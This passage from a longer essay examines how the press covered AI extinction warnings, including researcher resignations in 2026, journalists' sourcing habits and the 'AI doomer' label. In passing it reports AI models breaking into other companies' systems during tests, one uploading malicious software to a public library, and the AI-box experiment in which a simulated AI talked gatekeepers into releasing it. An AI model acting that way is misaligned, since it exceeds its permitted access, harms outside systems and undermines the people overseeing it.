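Russell and Yudkowsky differ more clearly in the kind of attention they receive. The BBC asked Russell to explain the subject to the public, European officials asked him about legislation, and the Future of Life Institute consulted him on the pause letter. Yudkowsky's warning came up at the White House in a question that made reporters laugh. Russell is a safer choice for institutions because inviting a professor who wrote the standard textbook doesn't look like endorsing a crank.

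Russell's reputation gave him less control over how journalists presented him. He told Fortson he wouldn't give an interview unless the newspaper agreed not to illustrate it with a Terminator, the killer robot from the films. One had recently appeared beside a review of his book. Fortson found this slightly ironic, since Russell was behind *Slaughterbots* and had himself used frightening images to make people notice a danger.

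The three headlines from 2026 follow the same pattern. They mention extinction, the impossibility of alignment, and weapons in billions of hands, but not machines that are uncertain about what people want. This is a very small sample, but someone who read only these headlines could think Russell and Yudkowsky had the same message.

People who heard the whole Reith series would have understood the difference, but might have come away with another narrow view of the field. Scott worried that the BBC had made Russell "the de facto expert voice" on autonomous weapons, so that any later contribution would look like a reply to him. The same could happen with AI safety in general. Many researchers who share Russell's concern don't work on assistance games, but listeners could easily have mistaken his solution for the field's.

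## Public resignations by AI company researchers

Russell's authority comes from his research and his textbook. A less well-known researcher at an AI company can get the public's attention by resigning and explaining why.

Resigning helps a researcher's warning get attention and be believed. The researcher has worked with systems the public hasn't seen, and with some of the people who build them. Giving up a well-paid job makes the warning look sincere. The resignation is also a new event, which gives reporters a reason to cover an argument that may be years old.

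A researcher who resigns publicly may be sincere but wrong, and may know little about the company outside their own team. The public also hears from a skewed sample, because researchers who weigh the same risks and decide to stay rarely make the news.

### The earlier departures

Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 made news worldwide, but he was already famous. The next well-known departures were from OpenAI in May 2024. Sutskever, its chief scientist, resigned amid disputes over how much priority to give safety, six months after the board briefly removed Altman as chief executive. Leike left the same month and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), the post drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg thought much of the public saw the OpenAI departures as an internal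 company matter.

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". It got about a million views in two days. Sharma blamed a series of connected crises, and Gizmodo mocked a footnote that called them a "poly-crisis" and cited a book about "CosmoErotic Humanism". Readers would have struggled to tell from the letter what Anthropic was doing wrong. Sharma planned to study poetry and drop out of public view rather than become a spokesperson.

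In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, and later reports put the total at about 1,400. The letter is much better evidence of what employees think than any single resignation, but it drew less attention than the resignation that followed it.

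### Jacob Coxon's post

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. His job was to make models more capable, and he was not a safety researcher.

Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were both "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he said OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as careful. Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives feared this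 in private but toned it down for the press. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

He was milder in interviews. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but expected the pressure of the race to make companies cut corners later. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). He also said that today's AI did not threaten civilisation. He therefore objected mostly to taking part in the race at all, and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any particular rule.

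Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months (six weeks, according to some critics), so his inside knowledge of the company was fairly limited. Fortune wrongly reported in the headline of *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that he had spent three years there. He left before receiving any Anthropic shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI and could in theory have gained from damaging a competitor, but this motive is unconvincing because he was harsher about OpenAI than about Anthropic.

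The post had more than 100 million views by the next morning and more than 150 million by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) recorded 169 million views and 790,000 likes on 13 September. That was about 28 times as many views as Leike's post had, but fewer than one like for every 200 views.

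Coxon told ABC News that he hadn't been hoping for a big response (*Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026). But paddo reported that 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting him, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Someone who gives a newspaper an exclusive presumably wants people to notice, and the preparation has no bearing on whether he was right. Nobody could have planned on the 169 million views, however.

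### His colleagues agreed with him

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same night that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, close to what some surveys of AI researchers have found. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He also called the risk from existing models "low", as GDN Online reported, and said he was worried that AI might soon begin to improve itself.

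Two other Anthropic researchers supported Coxon. Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who said he was speaking only for himself, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. He added that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

Journalists soon conflated these statements, and a reader could easily have missed that they were different forecasts. Coxon had said that AI could kill everyone by 2030, while Hubinger's 10% estimate covered the years up to 2036. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) began with three researchers warning that it could happen "this decade". Leong (2026) attributed Hubinger's date to Coxon in the headline *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*.

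Christiano made a more qualified statement. Yudkowsky had named him in 2023 as his most coherent technical critic, and in the week of Coxon's post OpenAI announced that Christiano was joining the board of its non-profit foundation. Christiano wrote that if companies built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected that "we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could die as a result. He did not say that everyone would die, but according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, he also thought that a catastrophic loss of control could come very soon.

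On 12 September, Amodei joined in with an essay calling on the industry to slow down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted his argument that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

In paddo's view, this agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that slowing down did not mean halting training. Coxon was much more pleased than paddo, and told ABC News that the essay was "a substantial step" towards what he wanted.

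### Candour, blunder or marketing

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a terrible communications error or deliberate fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a planned IPO that could value it at $2 trillion.

Even before Coxon's post, some critics suspected that AI companies' warnings were marketing. In June, when both companies were discussing a possible slowdown, The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) quoted Gary Marcus, an academic and well-known critic of AI hype, who thought the talk sounded like "pre-IPO marketing". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that would hurt its competitors. Both charges have some logic, since a product that could end the world sounds powerful, and a rich company can afford to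 comply with strict rules.

Neither charge fits the events of September very well. Coxon had given up his shares. Hubinger had said publicly that his employer had no plan for the worst danger its product might pose, which seems unlikely to attract investors. Sacks himself responded by demanding that Anthropic pause the share sale until somebody had investigated the claims.

The idea that Hubinger had blundered is more plausible, but Amodei's essay and interview a few days later suggest that the company did not see Hubinger's basic message as a mistake.

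Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, read Hubinger's reply as a candid description of the state of his own work. On this account, everyone involved believes the risk is real, but nobody thinks they can stop alone, because that would leave the technology to whoever worries about it least. This is the simplest explanation of the reply, though Anthropic may still benefit from a reputation for honesty.

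In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport accepted that the researchers were sincere but was furious with them, because they had said they were building something that might kill everyone and apparently had no intention of stopping. Newport doubted that agents based on language models can become superintelligent. He guessed that Hubinger meant one narrow kind of agent, with hacking tools and few safeguards, that runs unsupervised for days. He argued that companies could stop developing these agents with almost no loss of revenue.

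Newport probably misread Hubinger, who was worried about future systems that improve themselves. But someone who rejects the forecast can still reasonably ask why people who believe it continue their work.

### The Pentagon's answer and the missing remedy

Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, rejected Coxon's warning at a conference in Washington two days after it was posted. He said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and described the message as everyone's fears collected in one well-written tweet. He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could deal with the harms. Michael's department was in court with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, so he was not a neutral judge of the company. He didn't explain how the free market would solve a problem that Coxon blamed on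 competition.

Marcus objected that he knew of no realistic way for AI to kill every human, though he considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks.

Other critics objected more to Coxon's lack of detail than to his forecast. Forlini complained that he had supplied no documents or examples, named no project to shut down and proposed no law. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that the resulting fear would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that he wasn't really a whistleblower, because he had revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public.

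Coxon's authority came from having worked inside the companies, but apart from what his colleagues said in private, he disclosed almost nothing that only an insider could know. The most concrete evidence of danger came from the companies themselves. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The day after Coxon posted, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had got into real systems during security tests. In one, according to Gonzales, a model uploaded malicious software to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

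The complaint that he offered no remedy is weaker. Besides proposing the temporary ban, he told WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by agreeing on limits to AI that improves itself, and that international agreements could follow. This is vague compared with a draft law, but no vaguer than the 2023 pause letter.

### Why this post spread

Lichtenberg's explanation is that the public had already turned against the AI industry, largely because of data centres. Data centres were not a political issue when Hinton left Google, and few people were campaigning against them when Leike left OpenAI. Public opinion turned in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in one survey did not think it was good to build data centres rapidly, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat, had moved to pause or restrict them. People who resented the industry over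 their electricity bills may have been more willing to believe that it was gambling with their lives.

The earlier resignations only partly support this explanation. Leike's post fits, because it spread only moderately at a time when there was little hostility. Sharma's post doesn't fit, because it got about a sixth as many views as Leike's even though he resigned nearly two years later, just as opinion was turning. Lichtenberg could reply that opinion had barely begun to change, but then the explanation depends almost entirely on Coxon's case. Hostility to data centres probably helped, but something else must have made the difference between Sharma and Coxon.

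The most obvious possible explanation is what they wrote. Coxon made a plain accusation against two famous companies and said that people could die within a few years, while Sharma referred to a poly-crisis. Forlini added that OpenAI's July break-in had given the public a tangible example of AI going rogue. But the employees' letter came out soon after the break-in and did not spread nearly as far, so it can't be the whole explanation either.

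According to paddo, the replies were decisive because senior colleagues confirmed the story, whereas companies had met earlier resignations with silence. Hubinger's reply came early enough to have caused many of the views. However, paddo also counted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among Coxon's supporters, and Pachocki's call for "extreme caution" seems to come from a blog post published two days before Coxon resigned. The July letter had senior supporters too, so support from senior figures may have needed a story about one person to attract this much attention.

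Some of it may have been luck. Lichtenberg described an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and something as trivial as an early share from a large account can start one.

Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they already believed once others do. The term describes the researchers better than the public. It also implies that people had been hiding their agreement, whereas an availability cascade can make agreement look more widespread than it is.

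Data on who shared the post, and when, would help to settle this. If the post took off only after Hubinger replied, paddo's explanation would look much stronger. Lichtenberg's would look much stronger if the people who spread the post had mostly been complaining about data centres the month before.

### An employee instead of a theorist

When a reporter asked the White House about Yudkowsky's prediction in 2023, people laughed. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, was calling for a treaty on superintelligence. In a letter to the head of the United Nations and others, Jones acknowledged that some people feared the end of humanity and others saw marketing hype. "Either way, governments must now step in," he wrote, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’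 as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

The speaker's job can't explain all of this difference, since AI had also become far more capable in those three years. Not all of the political response resulted from the post, since Sanders had announced his bill to ban superintelligence five days earlier.

Still, an employee makes a different kind of claim from an outside theorist. Yudkowsky had to persuade people of a long argument about machines that did not exist yet, while Coxon mostly reported what the people building AI believed, which his colleagues could confirm in a sentence. According to Axios, the public began to ask why companies were racing to build something that their own staff thought could destroy us. It compared Hubinger's estimate to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Outsiders hear such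 a number as a safety warning, even though researchers may use it to express deep uncertainty.

The comparison is a little misleading because Boeing's head of safety would have crash records and test data, while Hubinger was giving a personal estimate about a technology nobody has built.

The episode also made it harder to tell the AI safety field from the AI industry. ABC News called Coxon a safety researcher, as Leong had, although he had worked on making models more capable. Newport described Hubinger and Marks as representatives of their company, even though Marks had said he was speaking for himself. Someone who first heard of AI safety that week could have concluded that the field was a department of the companies causing the danger. Critics had often called Yudkowsky a crank, but they could hardly accuse him of promoting a product. They could hardly call Anthropic's alignment lead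 a crank, but they could accuse someone in that job of promoting the company's products.

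## How journalists pick sources and how the "AI doomer" became a stock character

Coxon chose to put himself in the news, but most safety researchers appear there only when a reporter contacts them. Reporters have practical reasons to keep contacting the same few people, and they have settled on a stock label for some of them, "AI doomer", which politicians and investors now use too.

### Finding someone to quote by four o'clock

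Suppose an editor asks a reporter at eleven in the morning for an article, due at four, about a new warning that AI could kill everyone. The reporter probably can't judge the warning without help, and so spends the next few hours finding people who can.

A reporter on deadline can't wait for a researcher who wants to read the technical paper before replying, but someone who has been giving the same warning for twenty years can answer at once.

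Reporters also need sources who reply quickly. University researchers may be teaching, and company researchers may need permission to talk, while companies and campaign groups employ press officers to answer reporters. This may partly explain the pattern in the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study of eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. According to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, nearly 60% of the articles in the study were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the individual sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. So availability doesn't favour pessimists in particular, and in 2018 it mostly favoured industry.

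Journalists then have to fit each source's view into a sentence or two. "Everyone will die" fits easily, but a researcher who puts the risk at 5%, and means a permanent loss of control rather than extinction, needs a paragraph, and an editor will probably cut most of it. Alarming quotes may also attract more readers. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Matthew Hutson said that people naturally "engage more with threatening news".

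A reporter who quotes a famous person does not have to explain who the source is or why anyone should listen. Famous people are also easier to find, because a search for experts on AI risk turns up the people whom other reporters have already quoted, so each appearance makes the next one more likely.

Most articles need someone who disagrees. If one source expects extinction, the obvious opponent is someone who finds the idea absurd, because readers grasp the contrast in seconds. Scharping's (2017) article for Discover magazine, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, used this format. The format presents two positions but has no obvious place for a safety researcher who thinks the danger is real and probably manageable.

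Some of this is inference, because researchers can count the people who appear in print but not those who missed a reporter's call or whose quote an editor cut.

### Ten names out of 300

The best evidence that fame attracts coverage comes from a 2019 study by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute, Oxford's journalism research centre. They examined thirty years of American and British news. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), the study's main result was that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space.

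The institute's own announcement, which ICT in Education reproduced, was slightly different. Brennen and his colleagues started with the 300 experts whom other scholars cited most, and the ten of them whom the *media* mentioned most accounted for 70% of the mentions. The difference matters because if the ten most cited scholars had received most of the coverage, reporters would at least have been following the judgement of other scientists. The institute's wording implies only that a few eminent people got most of the attention. If the media had divided it evenly, any ten of the 300 would have received about 3%.

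The study also found that reporters favoured experts in industry over those at universities, and that only 6% of the experts were women.

These results show that coverage was very concentrated, but they don't show that it favored people who warn of extinction. Brennen and his colleagues counted mentions of highly cited AI scholars, so Yudkowsky and Musk would not have been in the sample. They also finished the count three years before ChatGPT came out. The same habits probably shaped later coverage, but nobody seems to have repeated the count for the years since 2023.

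The reporting was concentrated too. Nguyen and Hekman, whose research Ryazanov and colleagues described, examined 3,098 articles about AI from four American and British outlets over eleven years and found that a small group of "AI alpha journalists" had written a disproportionate share. One of them, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200, or about one in fifteen. Specialists like this presumably call the same contacts again, but they are also the reporters most likely to know a good source whom nobody has heard of.

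### The prestigious commentators

Famous people sometimes got more attention than AI experts. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) began by noting that comments by Musk and Hawking, along with Bostrom's new book, had "the media buzzing". It then turned to a survey of the world's most cited AI scientists, who thought it very hard to predict when AI would match most human professionals.

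In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) followed such warnings from 2014 to 2018. He called the people giving them "expanding experts" because they had undoubted expertise in one field and were extending its authority to another. He traced their statements from the press into government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. In the summary of his talk *AI hype and experts* (2019), he added that he considered the data behind Bostrom's book suspicious.

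Galanos's account fits the way reporters choose sources. Hawking was one of the most famous scientists alive, and Musk supplied lines like "summoning the demon". Reporters sometimes also went outside AI science for people to answer them. When Musk tweeted in 2017 that AI posed "vastly more risk" than North Korea, an article quoted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society turned to Ryan Calo, an expert on robotics law, for a rebuttal. Calo argued that nothing in the research suggested AI could fully reproduce even the intelligence of a lower mammal.

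Galanos may have overstated the absence of experts, since Russell was giving public lectures on the subject by 2015. Galanos's criticism also no longer fits the most prominent spokespeople. Hinton and Bengio are AI researchers, whether or not their forecasts are right. Disputes about other spokespeople's qualifications have continued.

### How much of the coverage is about extinction

Extinction is a small part of the news about AI, though someone who had read only the articles about Musk, Hawking and Yudkowsky might think it dominates.

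Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out the 16,312 that described some harm from AI and sort the harms into categories. One article could count in several categories.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles describing harms |
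|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk, less than 3% of the collection. In a test against human coders, the model that sorted the articles found at least 70% of the cases in each category. Even if it missed 30% of the existential-risk articles and wrongly added none, the true share would be only about 10% of the articles describing harms.

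The collection also leaves out paywalled articles. It ends before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book and before Coxon resigned, so the share may well be higher now. An average over almost three years hides short bursts, such as the week of the TIME article.

Ryazanov and colleagues studied 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Media attention to AI rose tenfold, so even if articles about extinction had remained the same small share of AI coverage, readers would have come across ten times as many of them. The articles also began to associate AI more closely with danger and to give experts and political leaders a more central place. The study can't show that ChatGPT caused these changes, though it is hard to think of a better explanation for most of them.

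Coverage of AI risk also varies with an outlet's politics. In the 27-country collection, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of the articles about harms in right-leaning outlets, compared with 6.8% in left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, looked more closely at American news. Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets both covered failures of AI safety, but right-leaning ones tended to write about AI annihilating humankind or escaping control, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable products, such as a chatbot whose guardrails were easy to break. Their readers could therefore form different ideas of what "AI safety" means. The paper supports this contrast with examples rather than a count, and only about 460 of its 7,893 American articles came from right-leaning outlets.

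Some news coverage of AI does not fit into two opposing camps. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, describes earlier research that found four narratives in the news: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the belief that AI should advance as fast as possible), immediate harm to society, and a balanced account of the risks.

### Where the word "doomer" came from

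The word "doomer" was rare before 2005, when people worried about oil supplies began to use it. Barry Popik, who researches word origins, found it in February of that year on a forum about peak oil, the point when world oil production starts to decline for good. A member classified the forum's leading contributors as optimists, moderates or doomers, and defined doomers as those who thought it was "all over for the human race".

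"Doomer" was already both an insult and a name some people proudly used for themselves. One contributor wrote that August about being a "happy doomer". The next month, someone submitted the example "I used to be a doomer, but then I remembered how to add" to Urban Dictionary. The word later spread to people who felt hopeless about climate change, overpopulation or the future in general.

By the spring of 2023 people were applying the word "doomer" to AI. Proof In Progress' *Doomerism Marketing is dangerous too!* (2023), a newsletter published eleven days after Yudkowsky's TIME article, used "AI doomers" as another name for critics of AI. It treated Yudkowsky and Gebru as leaders of the same alignment community. Gebru belongs to the AI ethics camp, so the label already covered people who disagree with each other.

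Investors quickly took up the word "doomer". In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen attacked doomers in a 7,000-word manifesto (Gordon, 2023, *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*). He wrote that some people were "paid to be doomers", which made the word an accusation about motives as well as a description of a belief. The newsletter Disconnect replied that Andreessen had motives too, since enthusiasm about AI would raise the value of companies he had invested in. Effective accelerationists used "doomer" in the same way, along with "decel", for someone who wants to slow AI down.

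By 2025 the word was in use at the White House. That August Sacks, who was still advising President Trump, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), his main evidence was that five American companies were competing closely, so no single model was about to dominate the world. That is a fair point against forecasts in which one AI suddenly leaps ahead, but it doesn't address the concern that any of the five could build a machine nobody can control.

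### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks went further and blamed Americans' distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), published in Fortune, describes Sacks's argument. He relied on Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations that work on existential risk or campaign for strict rules. She traced much of their money to a few donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She put the total at more than $1 billion and concluded that the movement was "top down" rather than grassroots.

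The funding exists, and it could affect news coverage without a conspiracy. A well-funded group can employ people to answer reporters, publish reports with quotable findings and train its staff to give interviews, all of which would help at the stages of source selection described above.

But Sacks went further and claimed that this money had changed what Americans think. His evidence was a survey in which 83% of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. China and the United States differ in so many other ways, including who controls the press, that the comparison shows very little about philanthropy. A better test would be whether opinion changed after the groups began spending, and changed most among people who had heard their message.

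The content analyses also count against the idea that donors who feared extinction bought the coverage of AI. Only 7% of the articles about harm mentioned extinction, fewer than one would expect if they had. Articles about lost jobs and election fakes were much more common, and newspapers would likely have covered those topics without a billionaire's help.

Open Philanthropy, which Weiss-Blatt identified as by far the largest funder, told Fortune that AI had enormous potential and unprecedented risks. Roytburg noted that the hundreds of organisations on the map used similar language but did not necessarily coordinate. A university laboratory and a group demanding a moratorium can share a donor and still disagree on most important questions.

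The meaning of "doomer" kept expanding. In a January article about Sacks's warning that pessimism could cost America the AI race, Fortune (2026) described the doomer mindset as the view that *unconstrained* AI would do humanity more harm than good. Yudkowsky holds that view, but so does almost anyone who thinks AI needs regulation.

### Anatomy of a profile

A profile gives a spokesperson far more space than a quote does, and some of that space inevitably goes to personality. The technology columnist Kevin Roose wrote the most prominent profile of Yudkowsky, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, which the New York Times published in September 2025, a few days before Yudkowsky's book came out. The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted it as *DoomsdAI*.

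The article opens with Yudkowsky telling Roose there is a 99.5% chance that AI will kill him. Near the end, Yudkowsky complains that people trade such probabilities the way they used to trade star signs, and says, "Stop making up these numbers." Readers therefore form their first impression of him from the number and learn only much later that he distrusts it.

The religious language in Roose's article starts in the headline. He calls Yudkowsky Silicon Valley's version of a "doomsday preacher", describes his old beard as "rabbinical", and introduces Rationalism, the movement that formed around Yudkowsky's writing, as possibly a religion. Some of this has a basis in fact, since Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and many people did change their lives after reading him. But unlike a prophet, who asks for faith, Yudkowsky claims to have an argument that anyone can check.

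The personal oddities include a gold top hat, which he had swapped for a newsboy cap after "observer feedback", a 1.8-million-word work of fan fiction with a sadomasochistic theme, and a self-published erotic novel, which he removed from Amazon to avoid putting off readers of the new book. The erotic novel is included for humor, but his Harry Potter fan fiction belongs in any account of his influence because employees of leading AI companies keep telling Roose that it inspired their careers.

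Roose was fairer than this list suggests. He included the condition on Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal that several outlets had left out in 2023. He explained how Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major investor, and told readers that these views were extreme "even by the standards of AI pessimists". He also gave his own p(doom) of 5–10%, calling himself "a tame moderate by comparison". That helped show a range of opinion, but the moderate view came from the journalist, and no other safety researcher appeared in the article to explain why they were less certain.

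Yudkowsky at first refused to cooperate because he thought people should care about ideas rather than personalities. He gave in partly because he hoped the publicity would win people over.

Levy's article for Wired, published the same month, used more religious imagery. In the opening, which the care providers' association LeadingAge Ohio reposted as *The Doomers Who Insist AI Will Kill Us All* (2025), Levy called Yudkowsky and Soares "AI extinction prophets" who had written a "doom bible". He also called them "self-appointed Cassandras", an odd insult because Cassandra's prophecies in Greek myth were correct but nobody believed them. He compared the book to notes scrawled in a prison cell on the night before an execution, and asked both men whether they expected a superintelligence to kill them personally.

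Other publications repeated the imagery. The Spectator called Yudkowsky "the leading prophet of AI doom", and Lawfare repeated the New York Times's phrase in an article about the book. The Spectator did choose an odd detail that was relevant to the argument, a 2002 experiment in which a person using a chat program played an AI locked in a box and had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out. At least two gatekeepers did, although they had been told the AI was dangerous.

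The predicted probability can also become part of the character. The Guardian's reviewer, in a passage quoted by Kip Currier, wondered whether a prediction above 99% reflected "hysterical monomania" or "especially thorough engagement" with the problem. Both explanations are about the man, and the reader would need his argument to decide between them.

A report can cover the same people without most of this. NPR's story, carried by Michigan Public (2025), called them "AI Doomers" and used plenty of apocalyptic language, but it also mentioned that Anthropic's chief executive had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. One sentence like that is enough to show readers that the worry extends beyond the people who wrote one book.

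### Does the character mislead?

The main problem with the term "AI doomer" is that people don't agree on whom it covers. *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes several meanings. One fits Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI. Another refers to people who believe extinction is inevitable and not worth trying to prevent, a view that is fairly common in talk about the climate but rare among people worried about AI. The term has even been used for people who think AI will put artists out of work.

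The fatalistic meaning of "doomer" is the most damaging. Yudkowsky encouraged it himself in 2022, when he announced that MIRI would aim for "death with dignity". But he later went on a book tour to demand a treaty, which someone who had given up wouldn't do. The label also implies a dislike of technology, though Yudkowsky told Roose that AI could be great for tutoring and discovering drugs, but didn't think these benefits were worth everyone's life.

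Even careful journalists can portray the stock character instead of reporting the argument. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* said that Yudkowsky and Soares left "no room for nuance or compromise" and did not offer the option of building something else. They are uncompromising about superintelligence, but they are open to allowing narrow systems such as AlphaFold.

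A politician can call someone a doomer without saying which step of their argument is wrong. The word also lumps together people with a p(doom) of 10% and people with one near 100%.

Still, the description suits some people well. Yudkowsky put "Everyone Dies" in the title of his book, so journalists have good reason to associate him with doom. Some people in and around the field use "doomer" as neutral shorthand for views like his, and a few who hold those views have adopted the label, usually in reply to someone who meant it as an insult.

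No better word than "doomer" has caught on. "AI pessimist" would include Bender and Gebru, who are pessimistic about AI for entirely different reasons. "AI safety researcher" would be worse, because it would make Yudkowsky sound typical of people who mostly disagree with him. If reporters used "doomer" only for those who think extinction is likely, it could even help readers see that the field contains other views. But Sacks and Andreessen use it much more widely, and readers can't tell from a headline which sense the writer means.

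### Too much credence, or too little challenge?

Other critics think the press has been too kind to these speakers. Freethink complained in 2023 that the public was getting "the science-fiction version of the AI story". It quoted Nick Diakopoulos, a Northwestern University communication scholar who later co-wrote the two studies of AI harms in the news, calling this a "Hollywood-ification" of public understanding. It also cited an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 that found many of them sensational and focused on warnings.

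Some critics think the underlying research doesn't deserve the attention either. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) describes a review by Jascha Bareis and colleagues of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of when catastrophe would become unavoidable. A reporter who presents such a calculation as settled science gives it too much credit. However, the review covered only peer-reviewed papers, so it will have missed some of the best arguments as well as some of the worst.

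João Magalhães, a lecturer at the University of Manchester, has almost the opposite complaint. He thinks newspapers should have given more space to people who want radical resistance to the way companies are introducing AI. He and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change and presented its arrival as inevitable, which Magalhães thinks helped the technology companies.

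These complaints are compatible, since a newspaper can treat AI as both terrifying and unstoppable, and so leave out the people who think it is neither. The complaints are also more about the quality of coverage than the quantity, because even a few articles can present a claim with too little scrutiny.

In his profile of Yudkowsky, for example, Roose asked whether progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, might offer better ways to control them. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed their mind about rocks falling off cliffs. It is a good line, and the article moved on. An interpretability researcher could have said whether the comparison was fair, which would have been more useful to readers than the description of his hat.

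The character may also have led people to take the subject less seriously. In September 2026 Axios reported that an online panic had begun when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. Researchers had been publishing such numbers for years, and hundreds of experts had signed the extinction statement in 2023. The discovery may have surprised people partly because many had heard the idea mainly as the belief of a strange man in a gold top hat.

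## Challenges to spokespeople's credentials and expertise

A spokesperson's lack of qualifications might bear on whether they are right about AI. Yudkowsky did not attend high school or college, and he has never built a large AI system. He has few peer-reviewed papers because he published most of his work on blogs or through MIRI. TIME nevertheless called him one of the founders of AI alignment.

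### The case against trusting him

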